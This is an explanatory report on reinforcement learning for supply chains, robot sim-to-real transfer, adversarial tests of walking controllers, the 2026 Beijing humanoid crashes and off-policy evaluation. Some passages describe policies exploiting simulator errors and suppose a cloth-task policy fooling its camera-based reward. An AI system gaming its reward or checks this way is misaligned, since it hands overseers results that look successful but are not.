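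Researchers often study this in the *beer game*, a classroom exercise in which a retailer, a warehouse, a distributor and a manufacturer each place orders with limited information. *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* (2017), an early application of RL to the game, aimed to reduce the chain's total cost rather than the bullwhip effect. All four players shared that goal, whereas real firms mostly pursue their own profits.

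*Collaborating in a competitive world* (2025) simulated a supply chain in which several firms learned to trade with one another. Order swings between customers and the retailer were large when demand was high. Firms with separate learned policies dampened the bullwhip effect, and their retailer's order sizes were closer to the cheapest size given by a standard formula than when all firms shared one policy. Firms with a shared policy also charged significantly higher prices, which may harm customers in a way that stock figures would not reveal. The paper predicts, but does not show, that separate policies will also control the swings in longer chains.

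Uncertainty about what other firms will do can itself make orders swing more, according to earlier research cited in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026). A policy that changes with every retraining could add to that uncertainty. Many studies with multiple learning agents avoid part of the problem by training all the policies together and then having each act alone. A company can do this for its own warehouses, but independent firms would have to share data about their stock and customers to train this way.

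The field results from Amazon and Alibaba cover only the retailer's own stock, sales and shortages, so they don't show whether learned policies make orders more erratic for suppliers. The replay simulators can't show this either, because their supplier delivery times stay the same however much the policy's orders fluctuate. Either company could find out by dividing the variance of its weekly orders by the variance of its weekly sales, for the same products under the old and new policies. A higher ratio under the new policy would mean that part of the retailer's warehouse savings had become a cost for its suppliers.

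## Why do robots trained by reinforcement learning fail outside the laboratory?

Amazon can test an ordering policy on recorded demand because a retailer's orders barely change what customers want. A robot's actions change its surroundings, so its developers have to calculate what happens next instead of replaying recorded data. They usually train walking policies in a physics simulator, then run them on a robot whose motors, joints and feet behave slightly differently from the simulated ones.

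Physical robots trained by reinforcement learning (RL) now walk and run well, but small errors can still topple them. In a 2024 test, a prize-winning team's controller failed to keep a robot balanced on flat ground when attackers combined misleading speed commands with errors of up to three degrees in the robot's tilt readings. RL training on physical robots, with people stepping in to correct mistakes, has since raised success rates considerably. The humanoids that crashed in Beijing in August 2026 probably failed to stop mainly because their teams had prioritized speed, and the engineers did not single out RL as a cause.

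### How a simulated walk reaches a real robot

A basic walking policy for a four-legged robot receives 48 numbers at each step. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, list them for one widely used design: the speed the operator wants, the direction of gravity, the body's velocity, the angle and speed of 12 joints, and the previous command to each joint. The policy answers with a target angle $q^{*}$ for each joint. A much simpler controller turns the target into a torque,

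$$\tau = k_p\,(q^{*}-q) - k_d\,\dot q,$$

where $q$ is the joint's present angle and $\dot q$ its speed. The joint then behaves like a spring with a damper, and the policy moves the robot by shifting the springs' resting points.

Simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. Each simulated robot earns reward for moving at the requested speed and loses some for straining its motors, and its attempt ends if it falls. Developers then copy the trained network to the real robot, often without further training. Grasping policies are trained and transferred the same way. Their inputs include camera images or touch signals, and they output finger movements.

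Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, survey what simulators leave out and how a real robot then misbehaves.

| Part | Usual simplification | Possible result on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Rigid bodies that touch at points | Objects slip or shift in the grip |
| Friction and mass | Inaccurate fixed values | Movements overshoot or stop short |
| Motors | Full torque at once | Late, jerky or unstable movement, especially at speed |
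| Battery | Constant voltage | Too little torque during fast movements |
| Sensors | Random noise of constant size | Wrong reactions to errors that last or grow with motion |

Motor delay matters so much because a standing robot is an upside-down pendulum. If its weight sits at a height $l$ above the foot, a small tilt that nothing corrects grows by a factor of about

$$e^{\,t\sqrt{g/l}}$$

in $t$ seconds. With $l=0.9$ meters, the tilt grows by 7 percent in 20 milliseconds and by 39 percent in 100. A policy that trained with instant motors makes corrections that are too small by the time they take effect.

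Grasping suffers most from errors in simulated contact. *Closing the Reality Gap*, a 2026 study of a robot hand, points out that simulators simplify soft materials and changing friction to save computation, and argues that policies therefore don't learn to use touch well. A policy can also exploit a simulator's errors, as when the peg-inserting policies described earlier learned to drop the peg and catch it at a better angle.

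Developers can reduce a simulator's errors by adjusting it to match measurements of the real robot, or by training a neural network to predict how the real robot's behavior will differ from the simulation. But gears wear and motors heat up, so a simulator that matches the robot at first may become inaccurate.

### Training in many wrong simulators

*Domain randomization* accepts that the simulator is wrong and trains the policy in many versions of it. For a walking robot, it works as follows:

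1. The developers list what they don't know exactly, such as floor friction, body mass, motor strength, delay and sensor noise.
2. They choose a range for each, for example a friction coefficient between 0.3 and 0.7.
3. At the start of each simulated attempt, the program draws a value from every range. It may also push the robot at random moments.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average return over all the draws.
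5. The developers test the policy on the real robot, correct the ranges and train again.

If $\xi$ stands for one set of drawn values, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_{\xi}(\pi)\big].$$

Developers hope the real robot will resemble one of the many versions. But because the objective is an average across those versions, a policy can score well and still fail on a rare combination of values.

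For policies that use cameras, developers also vary colors, lighting and camera positions. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* that varying these too much can prevent training from settling on a good policy. One solution is automatic domain randomization, which starts with easy conditions and widens the range of variation as the policy improves.

Even when training succeeds, a policy that works across many conditions can perform worse in ordinary ones. Suppose a two-fingered gripper lifts a 300-gram cup. Each finger has to press with at least $mg/(2\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. At $\mu=0.6$ that is 2.5 newtons. If training covers coefficients from 0.2 to 1.0 and the policy can't distinguish between them, it has to press with 7.4 newtons to hold the slipperiest cup. That is three times the force needed at $\mu=0.6$, and it may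 crush a paper cup.

Precision suffers in a similar way. A robot that slides a block across a table at speed $v$ moves it a distance of $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. Moving it 50 centimeters at $\mu=0.5$ requires a speed of 2.2 meters per second. If $\mu$ could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the speed with the smallest average squared error is 2.1 meters per second, which leaves the block more than 5 centimeters short when $\mu=0.5$. A policy with a memory can recover some of this precision because it can infer the friction from the first slide.

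### Measuring the gap

Da and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap of a policy $\pi$ as

$$G(\pi) = \psi_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - \psi_{\text{real}}(\pi),$$

where $\psi$ is any measure of performance, such as the success rate, applied in the same way in both places. This is a property of the policy as well as the simulator. A simulator that gets every color wrong has no effect on a policy without a camera. Conversely, a small error in friction can ruin a policy that depends on it, which is why the worst-case bound in the simulation lemma says so little about a particular robot.

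Real trials are slow, so estimates of the gap between simulated and real performance are often rough. If a policy succeeds in 95 percent of simulated attempts and in 17 of 20 real ones, its true success rate on the robot could be anywhere from about 64 to 95 percent, and the gap could be as small as zero or as large as about 31 percentage points.

Researchers can learn more by gradually increasing a disturbance and comparing the points at which the simulated and real robots start to fall. Shi and colleagues did this at ETH Zurich with ANYmal, a four-legged robot, using an attacker they had trained to make it fall.

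### Attacks on walking controllers

The attacker is an RL policy that observes the robot's state and chooses a disturbance at every step. It loses reward for as long as the robot stays up and gains reward for tilting it, shaking it or overloading its motors. Shi and colleagues limited the disturbances to sizes a robot might encounter in use. They also penalized abrupt changes, because an unrestricted attacker jumped between extremes in a way that real sensor errors don't.

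The first attack targeted the basic 48-number policy in simulation, with horizontal pushes on the body of up to 100 newtons along each axis, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram object. Four standard tests using random pushes of the same size never made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, but the learned attacker made it fall every time.

People did little better than the random tests. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks. Three succeeded, and their attacks took 4.0 to 11.5 seconds on average. An attacker restricted to similar information and speed needed 1.4 seconds.

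Random tests miss such attacks because the pushes have to come in the right order. If a fall required ten pushes in a row, each in the right one of eight directions, random pushes would produce that sequence about once in a billion attempts. For the same reason, domain randomization did not remove the weakness. A policy trained with random forces of up to 100 newtons withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them, but the attacker could still make the robot fall with forces within that limit.

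The second target was a much stronger controller, which Team CERBERUS had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in tunnels and caves. It observes the terrain, remembers recent movements and rarely fails in practice. The attacker could change three things, each by at most a tenth of its limit every 0.02 seconds:

- the speed command, by up to 0.5 meters per second forward or sideways and 0.5 radians per second in turning
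- the robot's estimate of its own orientation, by up to 3 degrees
- forces on the feet, up to 15 newtons, in simulation only

No single type of disturbance could make this robot fall, but any two together could. The researchers tested the first two together on the real robot. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the simulated robot fell, and the real one lost its balance in the same way before the team stopped the test to protect it. With errors of up to 2 degrees, both stayed up. The simulator therefore predicted the real robot's limit to within about one degree. The result is encouraging for simulated testing, but it covers only one kind of attack on a flat floor and doesn't provide a fall rate for the real robot.

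An error of 3 degrees is realistic. On a flat indoor floor, the robot's orientation estimate differed from motion-capture measurements by up to almost 3 degrees, and rough or slippery ground tends to increase the error. But in ordinary use, errors would occur at the most harmful moments only by chance, and the operator would also have to happen to give the wrong commands. The experiment shows that a dangerous sequence can occur within normal limits, but not how often a working robot would encounter one.

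Shi and colleagues then trained the stronger controller further, replacing the random disturbances with the attacker 5 percent of the time. They kept the share of attacks small because too many can make a policy overcautious. New attackers could no longer make the retrained robot fall, in simulation or in reality, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. It also kept its footing on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original quickly lost its balance. It followed speed commands almost exactly as well as before, with an average change of at most 0.008 meters per second.

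Surviving a new attacker is only limited evidence that a robot is robust, because the attacker may have missed a weakness. In one experiment with the basic policy, retraining protected the robot against pushes from one side, and the next attacker made it fall by pushing from the other. A second round of training fixed that too, but no number of rounds is guaranteed to find every weakness.

The same method also caused falls in a simulated robot with a conventional controller, which plans the robot's movements from equations of motion rather than learning them. The problem is therefore not specific to RL, and replacing a learned policy with a conventional one would not remove the need for this kind of test.

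### Rewards with unintended results

Reward misspecification also affected the attacker. Shi and colleagues trained one version on the negative of the robot's walking reward, a conventional choice for such attackers, to show why the attacker needed a reward of its own. This version scored well by making the robot miss its target speed and strain its motors, but the researchers wanted falls, and the robot stayed on its feet. In the main experiments, they got falls by rewarding the attacker for ending the walk.

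Reinforcement learning can also produce unplanned behavior that is useful. The robot Tiangong Omni won a 400-meter final at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026 with its hands held up near its face. Its developers had planned a human-style arm swing, according to Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026). Training with rewards in simulation gradually led to the other posture, which puts less load on the shoulder joints and keeps them from overheating. The posture surprised its designers but harmed nobody.

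### Reinforcement learning on real robots

Training on the physical robot avoids the simulator's errors, but each attempt takes time and wears the hardware. Many developers therefore start with a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large network that learns, mainly by imitating people, to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A VLA can usually carry out most of a task but may fail in the last few millimeters, for example when inserting a plug. Developers then use RL to improve those final movements.

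Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, describe one such system at the Chinese robot company AgiBot. They trained a VLA on demonstrations of each task, then kept it fixed. At each decision, the VLA proposes a short sequence of movements and a small RL policy adjusts it. A person watches and takes over when the robot goes wrong.

Simply copying these corrections would also copy the person's inconsistencies. BEE instead trains another network to predict how a person would correct each movement, and how much such corrections vary. With $\hat a_i$ as the predicted correction for one dimension of the movement, such as a joint angle, and $\sigma_i$ as its spread, the RL policy's own choice $a_i$ should satisfy

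$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \le \varepsilon,$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions and $\varepsilon$ a fixed limit. In a phone-charging task, the spread differed about threefold between joints. A deviation in the most consistently corrected joint thus counted about nine times as much as the same deviation in the least consistent one. The policy stays close to human practice where people agree and can look for something better where they don't.

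The next table compares BEE with an earlier method, RL Token, after the same amount of practice on a real two-armed robot. The last two columns give the share of training steps in which a person controlled the robot.

| Task | Success before RL | RL Token | BEE | Human control, RL Token | Human control, BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 58.3% | 100.0% | 22.5% | 12.2% |
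| Hanging up a snack bag | 0.0% | 21.7% | 85.0% | 62.1% | 17.0% |
| Aligning a cloth with a frame | 36.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.3% | 65.3% |

RL Token made the phone-charging policy much worse at first, but with about three times as much practice the policy reached 96.7 percent. A company that stopped training too early would have replaced a good policy with a poor one. A third method, which used no human takeovers, reached 93.3, 13.3 and 31.7 percent, hardly better than using no RL except on the snack bag.

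The robot succeeded in all 60 phone-charging trials, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5 percent. The phone and cloth scores both cover only the final, delicate part of each task. People controlled the robot for nearly two-thirds of its cloth training, so it was far from learning independently, though they did not intervene during the final tests.

A policy could also exploit the reward in the cloth task. Camera software measured how well the cloth covered the target and based the reward on that measurement. The same software judged whether each trial succeeded, counting a good overlap at any moment as success, so a policy that fooled the camera would also have looked successful in the results. Similarly, a gripper rewarded for appearing to hold an object could learn to hover between the object and the camera. Nothing suggests that BEE's policy fooled the camera, but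 a check by a person or a second sensor would rule this out.

Human corrections are less reliable when the robot is harder to control. *ROVE* (2026) explains that people who take over a humanoid must control its whole body and its fingers, and their corrections are often hesitant, inefficient or wrong. A method that treats these corrections as expert examples can learn the mistakes. *ROVE* instead learns a value function from both good and bad experience, which helps it select the better movements.

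Other results show similar progress and limits. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), RL with feedback from a world model raised average success on four real-robot tasks from 43.4 to 75.1 percent. The smallest gain was from 95 to 100 percent. Success on the hardest task, Push-T, rose from 23.3 to 48.9 percent, so the robot still failed about half the time.

Success rates don't measure damage. A robot can scrape a phone or overload a gear while completing a task, and a failed attempt may be harmless or may break an arm. Zhao and colleagues report that the robot jittered visibly early in training with RL Token but moved smoothly from the start with BEE. To compare the risks, developers would need to count collisions, excessive forces and replaced parts per hour, during and after training.

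Even a low failure rate can produce many mistakes. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, calculate that if a robot makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 percent of the time, it makes 100 mistakes a day. If a task takes 50 such movements and any mistake ruins it, the robot completes the task only $0.99^{50}$, or about 61 percent, of the time. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again can do much better. Rachman and colleagues also cite a projection that humanoid shipments will grow from about 2,500 in 2024 to about 82,000 in 2026.

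### The crashes in Beijing

A video posted on August 20, 2026, two days before the World Humanoid Robot Games opened in Beijing, shows a humanoid robot on a practice run. It sprints past the finish line, hits a padded wall, staggers backward and falls, and sparks burst from its hip. In *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*, Landymore (2026) writes that his publication could not independently confirm the video, though recordings from several angles suggest it is real. He also describes a video of a newer robot from the Chinese company Unitree running into an electrical box.

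Mullick (2026), in *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint*, reports that Unitree's H1 veered off course near the finish of a practice run, hit equipment at the side and buckled at the waist. Descriptions of the crash differ enough that they may concern different runs. Mullick gives no technical cause. The damage to the hip or waist shows where the impact was worst, but doesn't explain why the robot failed to slow down or stay on course.

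At the Games on August 26, Tiangong Ultra won the 100-meter final in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time* (Smith, 2026) reports that robots that beat Bolt's time could not stop as a human would and hit the padded wall at full speed.

The People's Daily Online explainer *人型ロボット100メートル走を専門家が解説 なぜ最後は必ず「壁に激突」するのか* (2026) gives three reasons why humanoid robots crash into a wall at the end of a 100-metre race. First, a sprinting robot leans so far forward that hard braking would throw it on its face, and its software prioritizes balance over slowing down. Second, it starts to brake only after its sensors detect the finish line, while a human runner prepares a second or two earlier. Third, the rules allowed the crash, as the clock stopped at the line and the organizers had put up a soft wall behind it.

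The physics supports this account. A time of 8.64 seconds means an average speed of 11.6 meters per second, so a delay of 0.2 seconds uses up 2.3 meters. A robot that then slows by 3 meters per second every second needs another 22 meters. To stay balanced while doing so, it has to lean back by about

$$\arctan(3/9.81) = 17^\circ,$$

after running with its weight well forward. An engineer on one of the Tiangong Ultra teams told the Chinese news agency Xinhua that they had accepted a compromise to get the most speed.

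The teams' priorities and the race rules therefore explain the crashes in the final better than a fault in RL does. Operator error is less likely because the 2026 rules required the robots to run autonomously. Hardware limits how hard a robot can brake, but a team can allow for that by making the robot brake earlier or run more slowly.

RL may still have contributed. The same developer used rewards in simulation to shape Tiangong Omni's running, and a policy trained mostly to run fast would have had little training in stopping. The developers could test this by ordering the same policy to stop from full speed in the simulator. If the robot fell or overran in the simulator too, the training probably included too little braking. If it stopped safely in the simulator but not on the track, the sim-to-real gap would be the likelier cause. If the recorded run showed that the order to brake came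 too late, the fault would be in how the system detected the finish.

Other failures at the Games included some robots collapsing at the starting signal and others twitching while crossing obstacles. In Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026), a Unitree engineer attributes the obstacle-course failures mostly to balance, the sequence of movements and body coordination. Either a learned policy or a conventional one may control all of these. Another Unitree engineer mentions errors in recognizing objects and failed grasps.

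Two other incidents have even less public explanation. A weightlifting robot lost its balance and fell forward onto the judges' table, according to Open Magazine's *It came for the gold, found the judges instead* (2026). On October 22, Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip at an event in Hangzhou. The company had not commented when Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) appeared three days later. Videos rarely show whether a robot missed a landing because of a bad policy, a loose joint, a weak battery or a slippery floor.

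Competitions also make failure look more common than it would be in ordinary work, because teams push their machines to the limit. In *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), the head of development for the Tiangong robots says that falls are normal in competition and that his team trains the robots to get up again. That aim is sensible for racing, but a robot that falls on a factory floor may hit someone before it gets up.

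### Why cutting the power is not enough

A fixed industrial arm has a simple emergency stop. When the power goes off, brakes lock its joints and the arm stays where it is. A two-legged robot needs its motors just to stand, so without power it collapses. If a rigid robot 1.7 meters tall topples over, its head reaches the floor at

$$\sqrt{3gL} = \sqrt{3 \times 9.81 \times 1.7} \approx 7$$

meters per second, or 25 kilometers per hour. Locking the joints doesn't help, because a statue can fall over too. A running robot adds its forward motion. At the speed of the Beijing sprint, a 60-kilogram machine carries about 4,000 joules, and it keeps moving after the motors stop.

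A safer way to stop is for the robot to slow down, crouch or sit, and cut power only once it can't fall any further. But this requires working motors, sensors and balance control, and a failure in one of these may have caused the emergency. People therefore also need to stay far enough away that a falling robot can't hit them, which rules out tasks such as handing someone a cup.

Safety routines can also interfere with a learned policy. Aljalbout and colleagues note that real robots often have virtual walls, or routines that bring them gently to a halt when communication fails, and that simulators usually leave these out. A policy trained without these routines may work against them. Developers can reduce this risk by including every safety routine in training.

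Technology journalist Koetsier (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that humanoid robots could start working outside safety cages within 18 months, but that the safety standards for using them without fences are far from ready. Companies including Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and 1X have large advance orders, he reports. The expert he quotes works for iMerit, a company that sells data services to AI developers, and argues that humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in building systems that learn from every failure.

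A standard for fixed arms can define "power off" as the safe state, but a standard for legged robots would have to specify how the robot gets to the ground, how much space it needs, and what happens if it falls on the way. It would also need a balance test. Random pushes would be a weak test, because the basic policy in Zurich stayed upright in all 1,000 trials with them but fell under every learned attack.

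## Can a new policy be tested before it is allowed to act?

Developers can partly test a new policy before it acts by using records of the current policy's decisions to estimate the reward the new one would have received. These estimates are good when the two policies behave alike and each decision has only brief effects. They become unreliable when the policies differ over many consecutive steps, and they can't cover actions the current policy never took. Companies therefore follow offline tests with small live releases. Even together, these tests rarely prove that a serious harm is acceptably rare, and the evidence weakens each time developers retrain the policy.

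### Estimating a return from old data

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating the return of a new policy $\pi$ from data recorded under a logging policy $\mu$. Importance sampling does this by reweighting the log. For $n$ recorded sequences of $H$ decisions each, the estimate is

$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}{\mu(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}r_t^i.$$

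The inner sum is the return of sequence $i$. The product is its weight, which is how many times as likely the new policy is as the old one to make the same choices in the same situations. The estimate is right on average if the company recorded the correct probabilities and the old policy sometimes took every action that the new one might take. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes a refinement that makes the estimate depend less on luck. It weights each reward by only the ratios up to that point, because later decisions can't change earlier rewards.

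Another approach is to fit a model of outcomes to the log and use it to estimate the new policy's reward. This needs no ratios, so the estimate varies much less from one log to another. But if the model is wrong, the estimate is wrong too, and there is generally no way to tell from the data by how much.

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's answer and uses the log to correct it. For a single decision it is

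$$\hat V(s)+\rho\,\big(r-\hat R(s,a)\big),$$

averaged over the log. Here $\hat R$ is the reward the model predicts for the logged action, and $\hat V$ is the average prediction for the actions the new policy would choose.

Take the shop from the first section, whose old rule ordered 20 units with probability 0.8 and 40 with probability 0.2, for average rewards of −14 and −6. The new policy orders 40 with probability 0.6, so its true value is −9.2. Suppose the shop's model wrongly predicts −12 and −9. The model alone then gives $0.4\times(-12)+0.6\times(-9)=-10.2$. Its errors on the logged orders are −2 and +3, with weights of 0.5 and 3, so the correction averages

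$$0.8\times0.5\times(-2)+0.2\times3\times3=1.0,$$

which brings the estimate to −9.2. Importance sampling is also right on average, but it multiplies whole rewards by the weights, while the doubly robust estimator multiplies only the model's errors. With a large log, it is accurate if either the recorded probabilities or the model is right.

For longer sequences, the program applies the same correction at every step, working back from the last. Jiang and Li tested this doubly robust estimator on a simulated car that must climb out of a valley, using 5,000 logged attempts. When the data was split in the best way between fitting the model and correcting it, the estimator was more accurate than importance sampling for all four new policies.

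### Why long sequences defeat the weights

If the new policy takes an action with probability 0.9 and the logging policy took it with probability 0.05, the ratio is 18. Ten such steps in a row give a weight of

$$18^{10}\approx 3.6\ \text{trillion}.$$

The new policy would make all ten choices about 35 percent of the time, while the old one made them about once in 10 trillion sequences. A log of a million sequences almost certainly contains no example, so the estimate leaves out more than a third of what the new policy would do. If an example did turn up, it would outweigh everything else in the log. The formula is still right on average over all possible logs, but a company has only one. With positive rewards, the estimate from a single log would nearly always be too low and, very rarely, far too high.

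*Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. According to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), this introduces some bias but can greatly reduce the variance. It also keeps the estimate within the range of the observed returns. If one sequence has almost all the weight, however, the answer is simply the return of that sequence. Analysts can detect this with the effective sample size,

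$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of sequence $i$. It equals $n$ when all weights are the same and falls toward 1 when a single sequence dominates.

A better estimator can't remove the problem entirely. Jiang and Li prove a minimum variance for every estimator that is right on average and assumes nothing about which parts of the past matter. This minimum contains the squares of the accumulated ratios, so it can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The doubly robust estimator reaches the minimum if its value function is perfect. To do better, an analyst has to assume, for example, that the recorded state contains everything relevant from the past. A wrong assumption reintroduces an error of unknown size.

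Weighting cannot recover the result of an action that the old policy never took, but the average weight can show that such actions are missing from the log. Suppose the shop's new policy would order 60 units 30 percent of the time, and the old rule never did. The weights should average 1, but here they average 0.7 because 30 percent of the new policy's choices never appear in the log. A learned model still produces an estimate for 60 units, but it is a guess that the doubly robust estimator has no data to correct.

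### Accepting only a policy that clears the bar

An estimate can exceed the incumbent's return by luck. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, therefore proposed a stricter rule in 2015, which is to accept a new policy only if a lower bound on its return beats a chosen standard, such as the incumbent's return. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, describe how this works for online advertising:

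1. The developers put about a fifth of the logged sequences into a training set and the rest into a test set.
2. They use the training set to find one candidate that looks good and seems likely to pass.
3. From the test set, they calculate a number that the candidate's true return should exceed with, say, 95 percent confidence.
4. They deploy the candidate if this number is at least as high as the incumbent's return. Otherwise the incumbent stays.

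They test only one candidate because testing two on the same data could double the chance of accepting a bad one.

The simplest strict bound, Hoeffding's inequality, uses only the range $b$ of the weighted returns. To bring the lower bound within $\varepsilon$ of the estimate, it needs

$$n=\frac{b^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

sequences, where $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error. With returns between 0 and 1, a ratio of up to 18, a margin of 0.05 and a risk of 5 percent, that is about 194,000 logged decisions. If each sequence contains two such decisions, the ratio can reach 324, and the requirement rises to 63 million sequences.

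Developers need far less data if they accept an approximate guarantee. A bound based on Student's $t$-test uses the spread observed in the data. In the single-decision example, if half of all decisions earn 1 and the rest earn 0, it requires about 8,500 decisions instead of 194,000. But the bound assumes that the average of the weighted returns is roughly normally distributed, which may be false when a few huge weights are missing from the log.

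Theocharous and colleagues compared such bounds on a simulator trained on data from a large company's website. A resampling method called the bootstrap certified improvements after as few as 50 users, while a strict bound needed the most data. Each user saw up to 20 ads, and when the simulator chose ads at random, users clicked on only 0.38 percent of them. At that rate, 50 users produce about four clicks. The bootstrap assumes that its data fairly represents everything that could happen, which is risky with so few clicks.

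Other researchers have also tried to reduce the amount of data needed. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) combined the bootstrap with learned models and needed far less data than importance sampling, though a bad model can mislead this method too. A benchmark in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) included versions of the 2015 method with the confidence set to 10 percent or even zero, which leaves little of the guarantee.

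A company can also make a smaller change, such as following the new policy 10 percent of the time and the old policy otherwise. The probability of 0.05 in the earlier example then rises to 0.135 instead of 0.9, so the ratio is 2.7 instead of 18. Over ten steps, the ratios multiply to about 21,000 instead of 3.6 trillion. This mixture is much easier to test, but it captures only a small part of any improvement.

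A larger safety margin blocks more bad policies but can also reject good ones, and a company doesn't know in advance whether its candidates are mostly good or bad. In Jiang and Li's experiments with the simulated car, most candidates were better than the old policy, and the method produced the largest gains with no safety margin. When the researchers deliberately trained candidates to be bad, smaller margins let more of them through.

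### When the guarantee wears out

The 5 percent risk applies to a single update. Over $k$ updates, the chance of accepting at least one policy below the required standard can be as high as $k\delta$, as Thomas (2017) noted in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, correcting a misprint in the original paper. After 20 updates at 5 percent each, the method no longer guarantees anything about the series as a whole. A system that retrains daily reaches that point in under three weeks. To keep the total risk at 5 percent over a year of weekly updates, a company would have to test each at about 0.1 percent. Under Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 2.3 times as much data per update, which is feasible if the company plans for it.

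Checking the results too often causes a similar problem. Bongers, a researcher at the Dutch institute CWI, explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. An analyst who keeps collecting data until the interval favors the new policy will too often stop during a lucky stretch. The remedy is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals designed to hold at every sample size at once, so the analyst can stop at any time. Bongers has derived an approximate version for RL that is valid for large samples.

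All these bounds also assume that the future will resemble the log. Theocharous and colleagues tested this assumption on about 300,000 visits to the website of a hotel and entertainment company. Within several days, the estimated click rate of one new policy fell from 10 percent almost to zero and then recovered. A bound calculated from the early visits would have been badly wrong a few days later. Forecasting the next value from the trend reduced the typical prediction error from 0.036 to 0.025. On data from a bank, where click rates were steadier, forecasting made no difference.

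### Choosing among policies offline

Companies often want to pick the best of several policies, which seems easier than estimating each one's return precisely. Rawat simulated this choice for a shop that offers each of 40 successive customers a discount of zero to 25 percent. Customers get used to discounts, so the more generous the shop has been, the less attractive any given discount becomes.

The six candidates included three fixed discounts (zero, 5 and 10 percent) and a policy trained by offline RL. Never offering a discount earned the most, 3.95 per sequence, and the offline RL policy came fourth with 3.64. The worst candidate earned 3.61. Rawat then tried to identify the best candidate from logs of 500 sequences and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. The table shows how much return the shop would lose, on average, by deploying the policy that each method ranked first. Picking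 one of the six at random would lose 0.20.

| Source of the log | Learned value function | Doubly robust | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random discounts | 0.210 | 0.175 | 0.265 |
| One existing policy with some random discounts | 0.246 | 0.181 | 0.326 |
| Seven past policies | 0.038 | 0.073 | 0.268 |

With the first two logs, none of the methods did clearly better than picking at random. This is surprising for the first log, because its random discounts covered every action equally, as in a well-run experiment. But random discounts also keep customers used to medium discounts, so the log contained hardly any of the situations relevant to a shop that never offers discounts. Customers of such a shop soon stop expecting them, and three-quarters of the situations it would face lay at or beyond the extreme edge of the log.

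The third log came from a shop that had changed its pricing policy over time, so it included customers with many different expectations. The value function learned from this log usually led to the best policy or one nearly as good. Records from several different past policies can therefore be more useful to a company than the same amount of data from one randomized policy.

Importance sampling did worse than chance with every log. With the second log, its average loss was 0.326, close to the largest possible loss of 0.337. With random discounts, the effective sample size for the best policy was 1.5 out of 500. Importance sampling probably chose poorly because it usually undervalues policies whose sequences are missing from the log, so policies that resemble the old one look best.

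The candidates' true returns differed by only about 9 percent, so a disastrous policy might have been easier to spot. Larger logs would help importance sampling, but they would help the learned value function much less if the new sequences still covered the wrong situations.

### Facebook's Horizon platform

Facebook built these methods into a complete process for developing and releasing RL policies. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, illustrate it with a policy that decides whether to send a notification to someone's phone or drop it:

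1. For every possible notification, the live system records the situation, the available actions, the choice it made and the probability of that choice. Results such as visits and interactions may arrive hours or days later.
2. A program joins these records into a sequence for each person. The reward is a weighted sum of the results, with a penalty for each notification sent. Developers set the weights at training time, so they can try another reward without collecting new data.
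3. A screening tool fits a model to the data and checks whether the problem suits RL. If the current situation doesn't help predict the next one, for example, a simpler method is enough.
4. The algorithm learns the values of sending and dropping, at first only from the old system's records.
5. Six estimators, including importance sampling, a learned model and several doubly robust versions, predict how the new policy would perform. They can do this for each recorded result separately as well as for the total reward.
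6. The policy goes live for a fraction of users, with some random choices. It then retrains every day on the data it produces.

The live policy sends a notification if it estimates that sending is better than dropping by at least a certain threshold. A controller keeps adjusting this threshold so that the policy sends about the same share of notifications as the old system. A faulty value function can therefore make the policy send the wrong notifications, but is unlikely to make it send far too many. Random choices matter for the next round of testing, because a policy that always drops a certain kind of notification leaves no record of what would have happened if it had sent one.

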